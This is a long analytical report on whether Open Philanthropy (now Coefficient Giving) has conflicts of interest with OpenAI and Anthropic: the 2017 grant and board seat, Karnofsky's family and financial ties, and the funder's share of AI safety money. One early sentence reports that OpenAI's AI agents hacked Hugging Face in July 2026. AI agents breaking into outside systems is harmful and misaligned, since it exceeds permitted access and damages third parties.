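# Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and the independence of AI safety critics

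## The funder, the two companies and what counts as a conflict of interest

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American grantmaking organisation and the largest philanthropic funder of work on AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. Many of the research groups, think tanks and publications that examine AI companies depend on its grants. It also has ties to two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and took a seat on the board. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, and its main donors were early investors in Anthropic. These ties raise the question of whether the public can trust a group to criticise a company when the group's main funder has ties to that company.

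In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to analyse the breach, including Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory. According to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient Giving helped Redwood get started and granted it $36 million in November 2025. Redwood's researchers were therefore investigating a serious failure at an organisation whose board their funder had once sat on. The arrangement alone does not show whether they went easy on OpenAI, but it is understandable that people ask.

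### How the money moves

Most of the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook. In 2011 he and his wife, Cari Tuna, started a foundation, Good Ventures, to give the fortune away. Good Ventures has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so it relies on others to find grants. Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* describes the organisation's role as "outsourced foundation staff". The organisation grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017).

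A typical AI grant starts when a Coefficient Giving grantmaker finds a group, more often through the organisation's own research than through an open application, and investigates it. Coefficient Giving's 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* explains that only one person besides the investigator now has to actively approve the grant. The recommendation then goes to a donor, usually Good Ventures. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, the money can come from the Good Ventures Foundation, from a charity or a social welfare organisation that carry Coefficient Giving's name, or from donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors suggest where the money should go.

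The usual shorthand, "Coefficient Giving funds them", is fine as long as one remembers that both the staff who recommend grants and the couple whose fortune pays for them have a say. Weeks before it was renamed Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy wrote in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it sometimes finds outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures opts not to pursue, such as some conservative AI policy groups. A tie that matters to Moskovitz and Tuna could therefore affect a grant even if nobody on the staff shares it.

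### The new name and the other donors

The organisation changed its name because it wanted to advise more donors. It had worked mainly for Good Ventures for most of its history, and outsiders treated the two as the same thing, which Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) calls a "fair assumption". But other donors had given over $100 million on its advice in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, according to its announcement on the day of the change (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its former programme areas became funds that outside donors can join, and it invites anyone who can give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch.

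So far, little of this has made AI safety groups less dependent on one couple's fortune. The two joint funds that Coefficient Giving presented as models deal with lead poisoning and economic growth. In a statement for *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, a March 2026 news article in Transformer, it said it had raised more than $300 million from others for global health and wellbeing over the last few years. (Transformer covers AI policy and discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own primary funder.) Good Ventures remains the main source of money for AI grants. Coefficient Giving staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they expected to move about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money into AI grants in 2026, plus an unstated amount from dozens of other funders.

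The old name also referred to a practice of openness that the organisation had mostly dropped. In its early years, Open Philanthropy published notes from nearly every conversation it had with an expert, but Coefficient Giving conceded that it did not maintain this "radical transparency" as it grew. Outsiders who want to add up its AI grants now rely on those listed on its website and don't know how much the list omits.

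### How much of the field it pays for

In an October 2025 post appealing for other donors to fund AI safety, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it and Good Ventures were "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding". It asked other donors to "correct our blind spots" and admitted that it had been slow to see that progress in AI was making technical safety research more worth funding, and that a smaller fund had moved into that gap first. It said many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source, and that it had occasionally matched other donors' gifts one for one to help them achieve this. The post gives no percentage, and it does not cite the organisation's ties to AI companies as a reason for wanting other donors.

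Any percentage has to be calculated from partial figures. The most useful are in a table of eleven funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest for people seeking or giving grants. Coefficient Giving has also published its yearly totals for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. The size of the whole field in 2024 can be calculated from the October 2025 post, where Open Philanthropy estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion, was about twenty times as large.

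| Year | Coefficient Giving | Whole field | Share | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $450–750 million | 22–37% | Own total, divided by the field size that the climate comparison implies |
| 2025 | $400 million | about $554 million | about 72% | Sum of the bulletin's rows |
| 2025 | $351 million | about $505 million | about 70% | The same sum, with Coefficient Giving's own total in place of the bulletin's |
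| 2026 (expected) | $1 billion | about $1.8 billion | about 56% | Sum of the bulletin's forecasts |

The 2024 figure does not fit with the others. If it were right, all other donors together would have given at least $280 million in 2024, then cut their giving by nearly half to the $154 million the bulletin reports for 2025. That is hard to believe, because Longview Philanthropy, the next largest funder, more than doubled its giving that year. The two totals probably count different things. Open Philanthropy may have used a broader definition of the field when it made the climate comparison, and the $168 million may leave out some of its policy grants. Neither post explains the difference.

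The best available estimate of Coefficient Giving's share is roughly 70 per cent in 2025, and the data support little more precision than that. The bulletin counts only the grants that Coefficient Giving has made public, which lowers the share. It omits donors its compiler did not know of, which raises the share, and it counts some money twice because a few funders on the list give to each other.

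The fall in Coefficient Giving's share to 56 per cent in 2026 rests on forecasts, some of them crude. For Longview, the compiler doubled six months of growth. Even if the forecasts are right, that share can shrink without the field becoming any more independent of the companies, because just under a third of the money expected from other funders comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large part of OpenAI.

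Judging how much a group stands to lose also requires its own accounts, not just an average for the field, because some groups get most of their budget from Coefficient Giving and others get nothing.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. It is now a company controlled by the OpenAI Foundation, which holds 26 per cent of the shares and appoints the board (Olson, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, 2026). OpenAI has postponed its stock-market listing to the first half of 2027 and is seeking new investment at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

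Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021. Dario Amodei is its chief executive, and his sister Daniela, who is married to Karnofsky, is its president. The company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 in the largest public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Several of its founders have long-standing links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Coefficient Giving's founders and many of its early staff came from the same community or sympathised with it.

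### What a conflict of interest is

A conflict of interest exists when a second interest could sway a judgement that others rely on, whether or not it does. Coefficient Giving's staff judge which groups deserve money, and those groups judge how responsibly OpenAI and Anthropic behave. Legislators, journalists and the companies' customers rely on the groups' conclusions, usually without knowing who paid for the work.

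Conflicts of interest can be personal or institutional. A personal conflict arises from an individual's family, friendships, job or wealth, and Karnofsky's marriage is the best-known example here. An institutional conflict arises from an organisation's own interests, such as a budget that depends on a company's share price. An individual can withdraw from the decision on a particular grant, but an organisation with a stake in a company's fortunes has nobody to hand the decision to.

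Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, described a developing institutional conflict of interest. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, had told Smith that new AI wealth might add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Coefficient Giving, which Smith described as a favourite of Anthropic's executives, stood to handle a good part of that money. Stan concluded that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". That overstates the situation so far, since most of what Coefficient Giving has given away came from Moskovitz and Tuna, whose fortune began with Facebook. It is still a reasonable warning about the next few years, and an organisation can have a motive to please donors who have not yet given it anything.

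Smith also told Berger that some people see Coefficient Giving as the "Anthropic Foundation". "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Berger replied, adding that he did not think it had the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between the two companies. He may well be right about how his staff feel, but a conflict of interest does not depend on feelings. A judge assigned a case against her brother's firm has a conflict before she makes any ruling, even if she would rule the same way about strangers. The family relationship is enough to show the conflict, while showing bias requires looking at her ruling and arguing that she would have decided differently without him.

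### Four links from a tie to a softened criticism

Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks. The article was about donations from Anthropic's own employees, where the money passes straight from the watched to the watchers. Coefficient Giving stands between the company and the critic, so the charge that its money softens criticism needs more steps:

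1. A tie exists between the funder and a company.
2. The tie gives the funder a reason to protect the company.
3. That reason affects the funder's grants, or grantees believe that it does.
4. Grantees say less against the company than they otherwise would.

Each link in the charge can be false even if the others are true. Ties are the easiest to check because most are on the public record, but they go out of date as board seats end and people change jobs. Anyone who makes the charge also has to make it separately for each company, because a tie to one is not a tie to the other. OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals, and their chief executives are on bad terms, so a funder that wanted Anthropic to prosper would have no obvious reason to shield OpenAI and might be glad to see it criticised.

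A funder can have a real tie to a company without having an interest in protecting it. A grant is a gift, so a donor that holds no shares in return loses no money when the recipient's reputation suffers. The funder may also have reasons not to protect the company. Open Philanthropy spent a decade funding work based on the premise that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and Berger told Smith that, with AI companies, "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves".

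Even if the funder has a reason to protect a company, that reason must influence the people who pick the grants, and outsiders rarely see that happen. A rejected proposal is weak evidence of such influence, since Coefficient Giving turns down many proposals, including ones it considers good. But what grantees believe about the funder matters as much as whether they are right. A director who wrongly thinks that attacking Anthropic will lose her the next grant has the same motive to keep quiet as one who is right. Keeping quiet for that reason, without being asked to, is self-censorship. The funder's share of the field matters a lot here, because a group with fewer other donors to turn to takes a bigger risk in testing whether its fear is justified.

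The silence is the hardest thing to establish, because doing so means comparing what groups published with criticism that nobody wrote. A group may criticise Anthropic less because it thinks Anthropic behaves better than its competitors. Transformer pointed out that many people at the monitoring organisations share a worldview with Anthropic's employees, and they might publish the same things with a different funder.

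Funding could also reduce public criticism of Anthropic through a selection effect. If a funder prefers groups that already think well of the company, its grantees will seldom criticise it, even if none of them is holding back. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, has publicly alleged this kind of selection, accusing Coefficient Giving of refusing her organisation money "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

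## The 2017 grant to OpenAI and its board seat

Open Philanthropy announced the grant in March 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit a little over a year old. Open Philanthropy promised $10 million a year for three years as general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Good Ventures lists the grant on its website in almost the same words.

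Open Philanthropy (2017) thought that funding OpenAI would probably do some good in itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It reasoned that if AI that could transform society arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, the two organisations most worth forming close ties with. Through a partnership, it also expected to learn about the field, meet top researchers and help make safety research a more respectable career. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and expected to argue for research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), close study of future policy problems and good basic research.

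Other AI safety groups received much less. In October 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest, received $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of OpenAI's grant, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017). Open Philanthropy said that it often hesitated to provide too much of a group's budget, but that OpenAI had significant funding from elsewhere. It conceded that this was "less true of other grantees in this space", so even then the safety groups depended on Open Philanthropy more than OpenAI did.

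### Advisers on the recipient's payroll

Open Philanthropy disclosed at the end of the write-up that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Dario's sister Daniela. In March 2017 the friendships and the engagement tied Karnofsky to OpenAI. People now cite the disclosure mostly as evidence of a tie to Anthropic, which did not exist then.

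Open Philanthropy's choice of recipient involved a conflict of interest. It wrote that it had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and it consulted those advisers again while working out the grant. At least two of them drew salaries from OpenAI, which stood to gain $30 million. They may have given the same advice if they had not worked there, but Open Philanthropy was relying on their judgement of their own employer.

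Karnofsky's new role created a second conflict of interest, because he was to help oversee safety at a laboratory that employed two of his housemates, one of them his future brother-in-law. A director sometimes has to tell management that its researchers are doing poor work, or side with the researchers against management, and both are harder to do impartially when a relative is involved.

As precautions, Open Philanthropy talked to other AI laboratories and safety organisations before it decided, and it disclosed the relationships when it published the grant, which it later stopped doing routinely. But it did not say whether Amodei and Christiano had stepped back from advising it on OpenAI, or whether Karnofsky had recused himself from any part of the decision. It also counted "informal relationships" between the two staffs as an advantage because they would make communication easier. Counting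 them this way is reasonable if the aim is to influence a laboratory from inside, but friendships with a laboratory's staff also make it harder to judge whether the laboratory deserves the money.

The advice was good on one important point, since OpenAI did become extraordinarily important, as Open Philanthropy had predicted it might. That doesn't settle whether a funder worried about AI risk should have helped OpenAI, which people began arguing about within weeks of the grant.

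### What OpenAI got for a cheap seat

OpenAI's founders and early backers had announced $1 billion in pledges, so the $30 million grant came to about 3 per cent of what the laboratory supposedly had. Some observers thought Karnofsky had got his board seat cheaply. The blogger Ben Hoffman (2017) drew the opposite conclusion in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He reasoned that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else from the deal, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. In making it, the leading funder of AI safety would be telling everyone that OpenAI was a safety project worth backing.

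In the comments, Hoffman said he expected this to mislead someone who, a year later, wanted to help with AI safety and was deciding where to put resources. That person would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants and take that as an endorsement. They would also notice that MIRI and the other safety groups, which Open Philanthropy also funded, had not spoken out clearly about OpenAI's problems, and would conclude that the experts agreed.

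Hoffman's argument is an early version of the worry about funded critics, but it doesn't assume, as the usual version does, that Open Philanthropy would punish criticism or that grantees feared it would. Even if the safety groups were quiet because they were busy or had no strong view of OpenAI, an outsider could mistake their silence for approval, and the grant made that mistake more likely.

His commenters were not persuaded. One, who disclosed that she was friends with the person who most strongly linked the two organisations, complained that he treated the whole deal as social manoeuvring without showing that it was. She doubted that OpenAI needed Open Philanthropy's endorsement, since it already had famous founders and could hire whomever it wanted. She said she had no inside knowledge, but offered some innocent explanations. OpenAI might have been happy to give Karnofsky a seat for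 nothing, and have charged for it only so that it could turn others away. Or perhaps Open Philanthropy wanted to spend $30 million on AI and nobody else could absorb that much.

Hoffman pointed out that the last suggestion contradicted Open Philanthropy's write-up, which put the partnership ahead of the funding. He agreed that the first suggestion was probably mostly true, but he thought it fitted his theory. He argued that if OpenAI had wanted only Karnofsky's advice, it could have invited him over to talk, and that making him a donor and a director added visible support.

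Another commenter, Kelsey, objected that pledged money is not yet available to spend, so $30 million might be a large share of OpenAI's usable funds. She added that the grant could be a trial, with more to follow if the partnership went well. Hoffman replied that this would make things worse. He believed that OpenAI's mission increased the danger from AI, so if the grant helped OpenAI grow, a safety funder would be adding to that danger.

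Kelsey was right about the pledges. Elon Musk, a co-founder and at the time OpenAI's biggest backer, initially pledged $1 billion but gave about $38 million in donations and rent payments, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. By OpenAI's own count, reported in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), it received under $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors during its years as a nonprofit. If those totals include Open Philanthropy's grant, it made up roughly 22 per cent of all the donations and as much as a third of those that did not come from Musk. The price was therefore not low, and Hoffman's inference from a low price fails. His point about endorsement can still hold, since a donor can provide both useful money and a useful reputation.

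OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy "responded with the proposal for this grant". That makes it less likely that OpenAI set out to trade a board seat for an endorsement, though it may have received an endorsement anyway.

### Whether OpenAI would have run short of money

The fullest public account of what would have happened without the grant is a series of comments by Dustin Moskovitz on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. After rereading messages from 2016 and debriefing Karnofsky, he concluded that OpenAI would most likely have moved up its 2019 fundraising round and the creation of its for-profit arm, or that its first donors might have given more. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started up at "effectively 0%".

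He also rejected the idea that OpenAI had sold the seat because it was desperate. He wrote that young organisations routinely give seats to major backers, and that Sam Altman's attitude had been closer to "we'd love to have you. no worries if not." He hoped the grant had slowed AI development and doubted that it had sped it up.

That last claim is less odd than it sounds. Donors could supply tens of millions of dollars, while investors could supply far more, and OpenAI would spend much of any money on computing power. If the grant allowed OpenAI to put off going to investors, it may have delayed the larger sums too. OpenAI (2024) dates its realisation that it would need billions to early 2017, about when the grant was made public. By January 2018 its co-founder Greg Brockman was telling Musk that people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. (His email is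 in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of documents from Musk's lawsuit against the company.)

A commenter on the forum reasonably objected that a laboratory has to impress investors before they hand over a billion dollars, and that in 2017 nobody knew which experiments would produce something impressive. He compared research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1 per cent chance of producing a breakthrough. A laboratory with no other money would gain a lot from $30 million, because 30 draws would give it a 26 per cent chance of at least one breakthrough. A laboratory that already had a billion dollars would be almost certain to succeed, so the grant would make no noticeable difference. OpenAI was in between. If it raised about $105 million in other donations, the grant increased its chance of a breakthrough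 from 65 to 74 per cent on these invented odds.

Moskovitz thought the analogy was bad. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, and had watched it raise several rounds of money with a good story and modest milestones. He added that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on its founders' pledges of up to $1 billion.

The records from Musk's lawsuit undercut that last argument. Musk contributed between December 2015 and May 2017, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*. In September 2017, after a quarrel over who would control a for-profit OpenAI, he emailed the other founders that he would no longer fund it unless they firmly committed to staying. Musk's pledge, the largest, was worth little from then on. Open Philanthropy began giving OpenAI $10 million a year in 2017, the year Musk's contributions ended.

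The annual payment was also large compared with what OpenAI planned to spend on computers. In July 2017 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wanted to expand its stock of GPUs, the chips that train AI models, from 600 to 5,000. He estimated in a message in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* that the GPUs would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. One annual payment from Open Philanthropy would have covered more than half of the total.

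Moskovitz is probably right that OpenAI would have survived, since Altman and Brockman were good at raising money and many people wanted to invest. His claim about speed is much less certain. The grant may have delayed OpenAI's turn to investors, or it may have paid for results that attracted them, and there is no way to tell how much of each it did. He is also defending his own gift, and he relies partly on the account of the man who took the board seat.

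The grant may have mattered more through the people it encouraged to work at OpenAI than through the money. One defender of the decision thought that effective altruists who took jobs there had brought forward advanced AI by between six months and three years, and that the money had had relatively little effect. He did not think the grant had caused most of them to go. Still, if he is even roughly right about their effect, the most consequential part of the deal was the endorsement, which Hoffman had worried about from the start.

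### Karnofsky's years on the board

When someone asked on the EA Forum what Open Philanthropy had done with its influence, Moskovitz gave a rather vague answer. He said he wasn't sure what he could share "for legal reasons", but that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them. He added that it was hard to show what any one director had changed. Another commenter recalled an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the board seat had led to improvements she could not discuss because of a confidentiality agreement. This is very weak evidence, since it is a recollection of a remark that gave no details.

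Open Philanthropy set a better test in 2017, when it planned to ask whether the partnership had produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". It intended to review the partnership informally every year and more deeply after three years. Outsiders would need examples of such differences to judge whether the board seat was worth having, and the grant's defenders have not supplied them.

Musk's lawsuit brought to light an email that Shivon Zilis, who was carrying messages between Musk and the other founders, sent him on 22 September 2017. She wrote that Altman had told her Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and had potentially offered a more substantial sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, though he had not firmly committed to it. Altman mentioned $100 million, more than three times the original grant.

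Musk heard the story third-hand, through Altman, who was arguing for the nonprofit structure that week and had a reason to make it look affordable. If it is accurate, though, Karnofsky was doing what Open Philanthropy had put him on the board to do when, six months after the grant, he objected to a change in OpenAI's governance and offered money to prevent it. The offer would also support Moskovitz's theory that donations kept investors away for a while. But in March 2018, Zilis reported that Altman was designing an investment for four or five large corporations, with returns capped at 50 times what they put in. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019.

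Karnofsky never had the votes to stop this alone. After Musk left in February 2018, the board consisted of Brockman, Sutskever, Altman and Karnofsky, according to OpenAI. Only Karnofsky had not co-founded the organisation. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined that November, Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial. By 2021 the board had nine directors, which reduced Karnofsky's share of the votes from a quarter to a ninth.

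The formal record may not show how directors felt about the conversion to a for-profit. In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow, a journalist who spent a year and a half investigating Altman, described a director who had apparently wanted to vote against it. A lawyer at the meeting warned that this could attract too much scrutiny, and the minutes recorded an abstention. OpenAI disputes the account. Farrow did not name the director in this account, so it does not establish that it was Karnofsky, although that would fit well with the email to Musk.

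Karnofsky has stood by the grant. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that much of its purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, and that it was "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been bad for the world. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but thought OpenAI cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place.

### How the partnership broke down

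The people who had connected OpenAI to Open Philanthropy were the first to fall out with OpenAI's leadership. According to reporting quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, Dario Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands during the talks that led to Microsoft's 2019 investment. The top item was OpenAI's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-minded rival that came close to building human-level AI first. Altman agreed, but Amodei then discovered that the contract let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger, which would have made the promise hard to keep. He and several colleagues later founded Anthropic.

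Karnofsky gave up his seat in 2021, citing the potential conflict of interest created by his wife's role in launching Anthropic. It would have been hard for him to stay, because OpenAI's directors see its plans and his wife was now helping to run a competitor. He had remained a director for about a year after the grant's three years of funding ended.

Helen Toner, an AI policy expert and former senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year. Observers have guessed that Karnofsky recommended her. Calling her the holder of "Open Philanthropy's seat", as is common, goes too far. The place promised in the write-up was for Karnofsky by name and did not include a right to choose his successor. Toner's legal duties were to OpenAI's nonprofit, and she had no obligation to follow her former employer's wishes.

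In May 2026 she testified that OpenAI's board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She described a wider pattern of secrecy, dishonesty and resistance to oversight. If directors could miss the launch of the company's most important product, a board seat was a poor way to oversee safety. She was describing a period after Karnofsky's time on the board, but her account casts doubt on the idea behind the grant, that a funder could learn what a laboratory was doing by joining its board.

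In November 2023, Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and a fourth director, Adam D'Angelo, dismissed Altman as chief executive. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Most of the staff threatened to leave, investors pushed for his return, and he was back in less than five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Chris Lehane, who was advising Altman, blamed a coup by rogue effective altruists. That explanation leaves out Sutskever, who had collected about seventy pages of evidence against Altman and whose complaints were about honesty. But the explanation persisted, and it portrayed the movement to which Open Philanthropy belonged as OpenAI's enemy.

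Some of the movement's members blamed the strategy that had begun with the grant. In the *Sam Altman Open AI Discussion Thread*, which followed the firing, one commenter complained that effective altruists had given Altman money and credibility for a board seat without good grounds to trust him. The commenter said they had then mostly refrained from criticising him, with Toner apologising for even mild criticism in an academic paper, until the board attacked him without warning after years of this restraint.

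The complaint is close to what Hoffman had predicted six years earlier, but it gives a different cause for the silence. Hoffman had written about outsiders misreading it. This commenter thought that people had kept quiet to protect their influence inside OpenAI, which would be self-censorship, though not for fear of losing a grant. The complaint is one person's impression, and it does not separate people whom Open Philanthropy funded from those who had friends at the company. But it identifies a drawback of having influence inside a company that Open Philanthropy did not discuss in 2017, which is that someone who hopes to persuade the company in private has a reason not to embarrass it in public.

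### What is left of the tie to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's formal connection to OpenAI is over. The last payment was spent long ago, Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Toner left in 2023. The grant came with no shares, so OpenAI's high valuation does not make Open Philanthropy richer. Musk's lawsuit will not revive the matter, because a jury rejected it in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The emails and testimony from the case are still just as useful as evidence.

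Coefficient Giving still has a reputation to protect, because it inherited the decision to give $30 million to a company that many of its grantees now regard as reckless. Moskovitz and Karnofsky have both defended the grant, and people who have defended a decision for years may be slow to accept evidence that it did harm. A grantee publishing a critical history of OpenAI's early years would have to discuss the grant, and might reasonably wonder how the funder would react. The problem is narrow and hardly affects criticism of what OpenAI does today, such as Redwood's analysis of the Hugging Face breach.

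The people who know what Karnofsky achieved on OpenAI's board say that confidentiality prevents them from discussing it. Anyone assessing whether safety funders should seek influence inside AI companies therefore lacks the details of the most important attempt.

The personal relationships that Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 have lasted longest, but they are no longer a reason to favour OpenAI. The Amodeis now run its main rival, Anthropic, and Karnofsky now works there too. After the events of 2023, if people in the funder's circle are biased about OpenAI, they are more likely to be too harsh on it than too gentle.

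## Family, friendship and staff ties to Anthropic

Daniela Amodei's connection to the people behind Open Philanthropy predates the organisation. In a comment on Karnofsky's *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), the post announcing his departure, Moskovitz thanked her for "luring him to San Francisco" about fourteen years earlier, when Karnofsky first met Moskovitz and Tuna. That meeting took place about a decade before Anthropic was founded.

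At least six people have worked for or advised Open Philanthropy and also had a close tie to Anthropic. The last column gives the position in December 2026.

| Person | Role at the funder and power over grants | Tie to Anthropic | Still live? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Co-founder; ran it, then shared the top job from 2021; left the staff in April 2024 | Married to its president; employee since January 2025 | Yes |
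| Luke Muehlhauser | Led grantmaking on AI governance and policy | Director until May 2024 | No |
| Joe Carlsmith | Researcher, 2019 to October 2025; his team's work informed the funder's priorities | Employee since November 2025 | Yes, but he has left the funder |
| Dario Amodei | Technical adviser in 2017, when the funder chose OpenAI partly on its advisers' views | Chief executive; Karnofsky's brother-in-law | Yes, through family |
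| Paul Christiano | Technical adviser in 2017 | Trustee until April 2024 | No |
| Zach Robinson | Former chief of staff; later ran a grantee, the Centre for Effective Altruism | Trustee, gone by October 2026 | No |

Karnofsky and Muehlhauser deserve the closest look, because each had a say over AI grants while he was tied to the company.

### Karnofsky's marriage and his wife's shares

For three years after Anthropic was founded in January 2021, Karnofsky held a senior post at Open Philanthropy while his wife was the company's president. He and Alexander Berger were co-chief executives from 2021. Berger led the health and wellbeing side, which left AI to Karnofsky. After a leave of absence, Karnofsky became director of AI strategy and Berger became sole chief executive.

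Karnofsky left the staff at the end of April 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. He explained in a post that he no longer did much grantmaking and that confusion about this was a real problem, especially since he was married to the president of a major AI company. Leaving made his position clearer, though it came more than three years after the conflict began. He kept his seat on Open Philanthropy's board "at least for the time being" and gave no date for leaving it. If he was still on the board after joining Anthropic in January 2025, an Anthropic employee was helping to govern the largest funder of Anthropic's critics.

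He has disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, who used to work at OpenAI. He left her shares out of one post because he expected readers to assume that she owned a lot of Anthropic equity. When people objected, he added both holdings but declined to say how much she had. In another comment he wrote that she had made a legally non-binding pledge to donate 80 per cent of her Anthropic equity, but had not pledged any of her OpenAI equity.

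Anthropic's stock-market filing made the size of her stake public. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) put it at about 241 million shares, worth $14.2 billion at the last private price and about twice that at the valuation Wall Street expected from the listing. If she honours the pledge, she will still have about $2.8 billion at the last private price. Her total includes some 264,500 stock options and restricted stock units (shares an employer hands over in stages) that belong to her spouse. So Karnofsky now has a stake of his own, worth at most $16 million at the last private price and somewhat less after he pays to exercise the options.

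The day after Karnofsky announced his move to Carnegie, a commenter, Adam Scholl, suggested that he might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if AI development paused. Scholl asked whether Karnofsky was doing anything about it, such as converting equity into cash. Karnofsky replied two weeks later that his wife was not planning to sell all her shares. He wrote that the decision was hers, that the shares carried important voting rights, and that selling them would make little difference to what he called "a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away," since he could not claim to be impartial while married to Anthropic's president.

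He is right that selling the shares would not make him impartial. The point about votes was reasonable in 2024 but is much weaker now. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders receives one special share with 50.1 per cent of the general vote and no claim on profits. Unless that company requires its members to keep their ordinary shares, Daniela Amodei could now sell or donate hers without weakening the founders' majority.

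### From the funder to Anthropic's staff

Karnofsky spent less than a year at Carnegie. Anthropic hired him in January 2025 without announcing it, and the news came out the next month, after he updated his LinkedIn profile. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that he was a "member of technical staff" under Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. He was working on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published rules on the safeguards its models need as they grow more capable.

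He had been developing and promoting policies of this kind for more than a year before he left Open Philanthropy. He once wondered publicly whether his conflict of interest should limit him to advising on safety standards or keep him out of the subject altogether. He eventually took a job at Anthropic, where his wife is president, which at least makes it clear that he is not a neutral expert.

Grantees are in a more awkward position. The Responsible Scaling Policy is one of the main things an outside group would examine in judging Anthropic, and a group that finds it inadequate is criticising the work of the man who co-founded its funder. He no longer picks the grants, but he spent years building the organisation that does, and many of its staff are his former colleagues.

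Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, also moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic and gave a much longer explanation. He had led the team that investigated the beliefs behind Open Philanthropy's priorities, including how likely advanced AI was to cause a catastrophe. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that he would help design Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should think and behave. He thought this might be the best thing he could do to help the transition to advanced AI go well, and he wanted to see from inside how a leading company worked. He believed Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked.

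Much of the rest of the post criticizes his new employer's industry. Carlsmith put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he thought Anthropic itself might cause such a disaster or play an important part in it. He did not think Anthropic or anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He wrote that a wiser world would not allow any of these companies to try.

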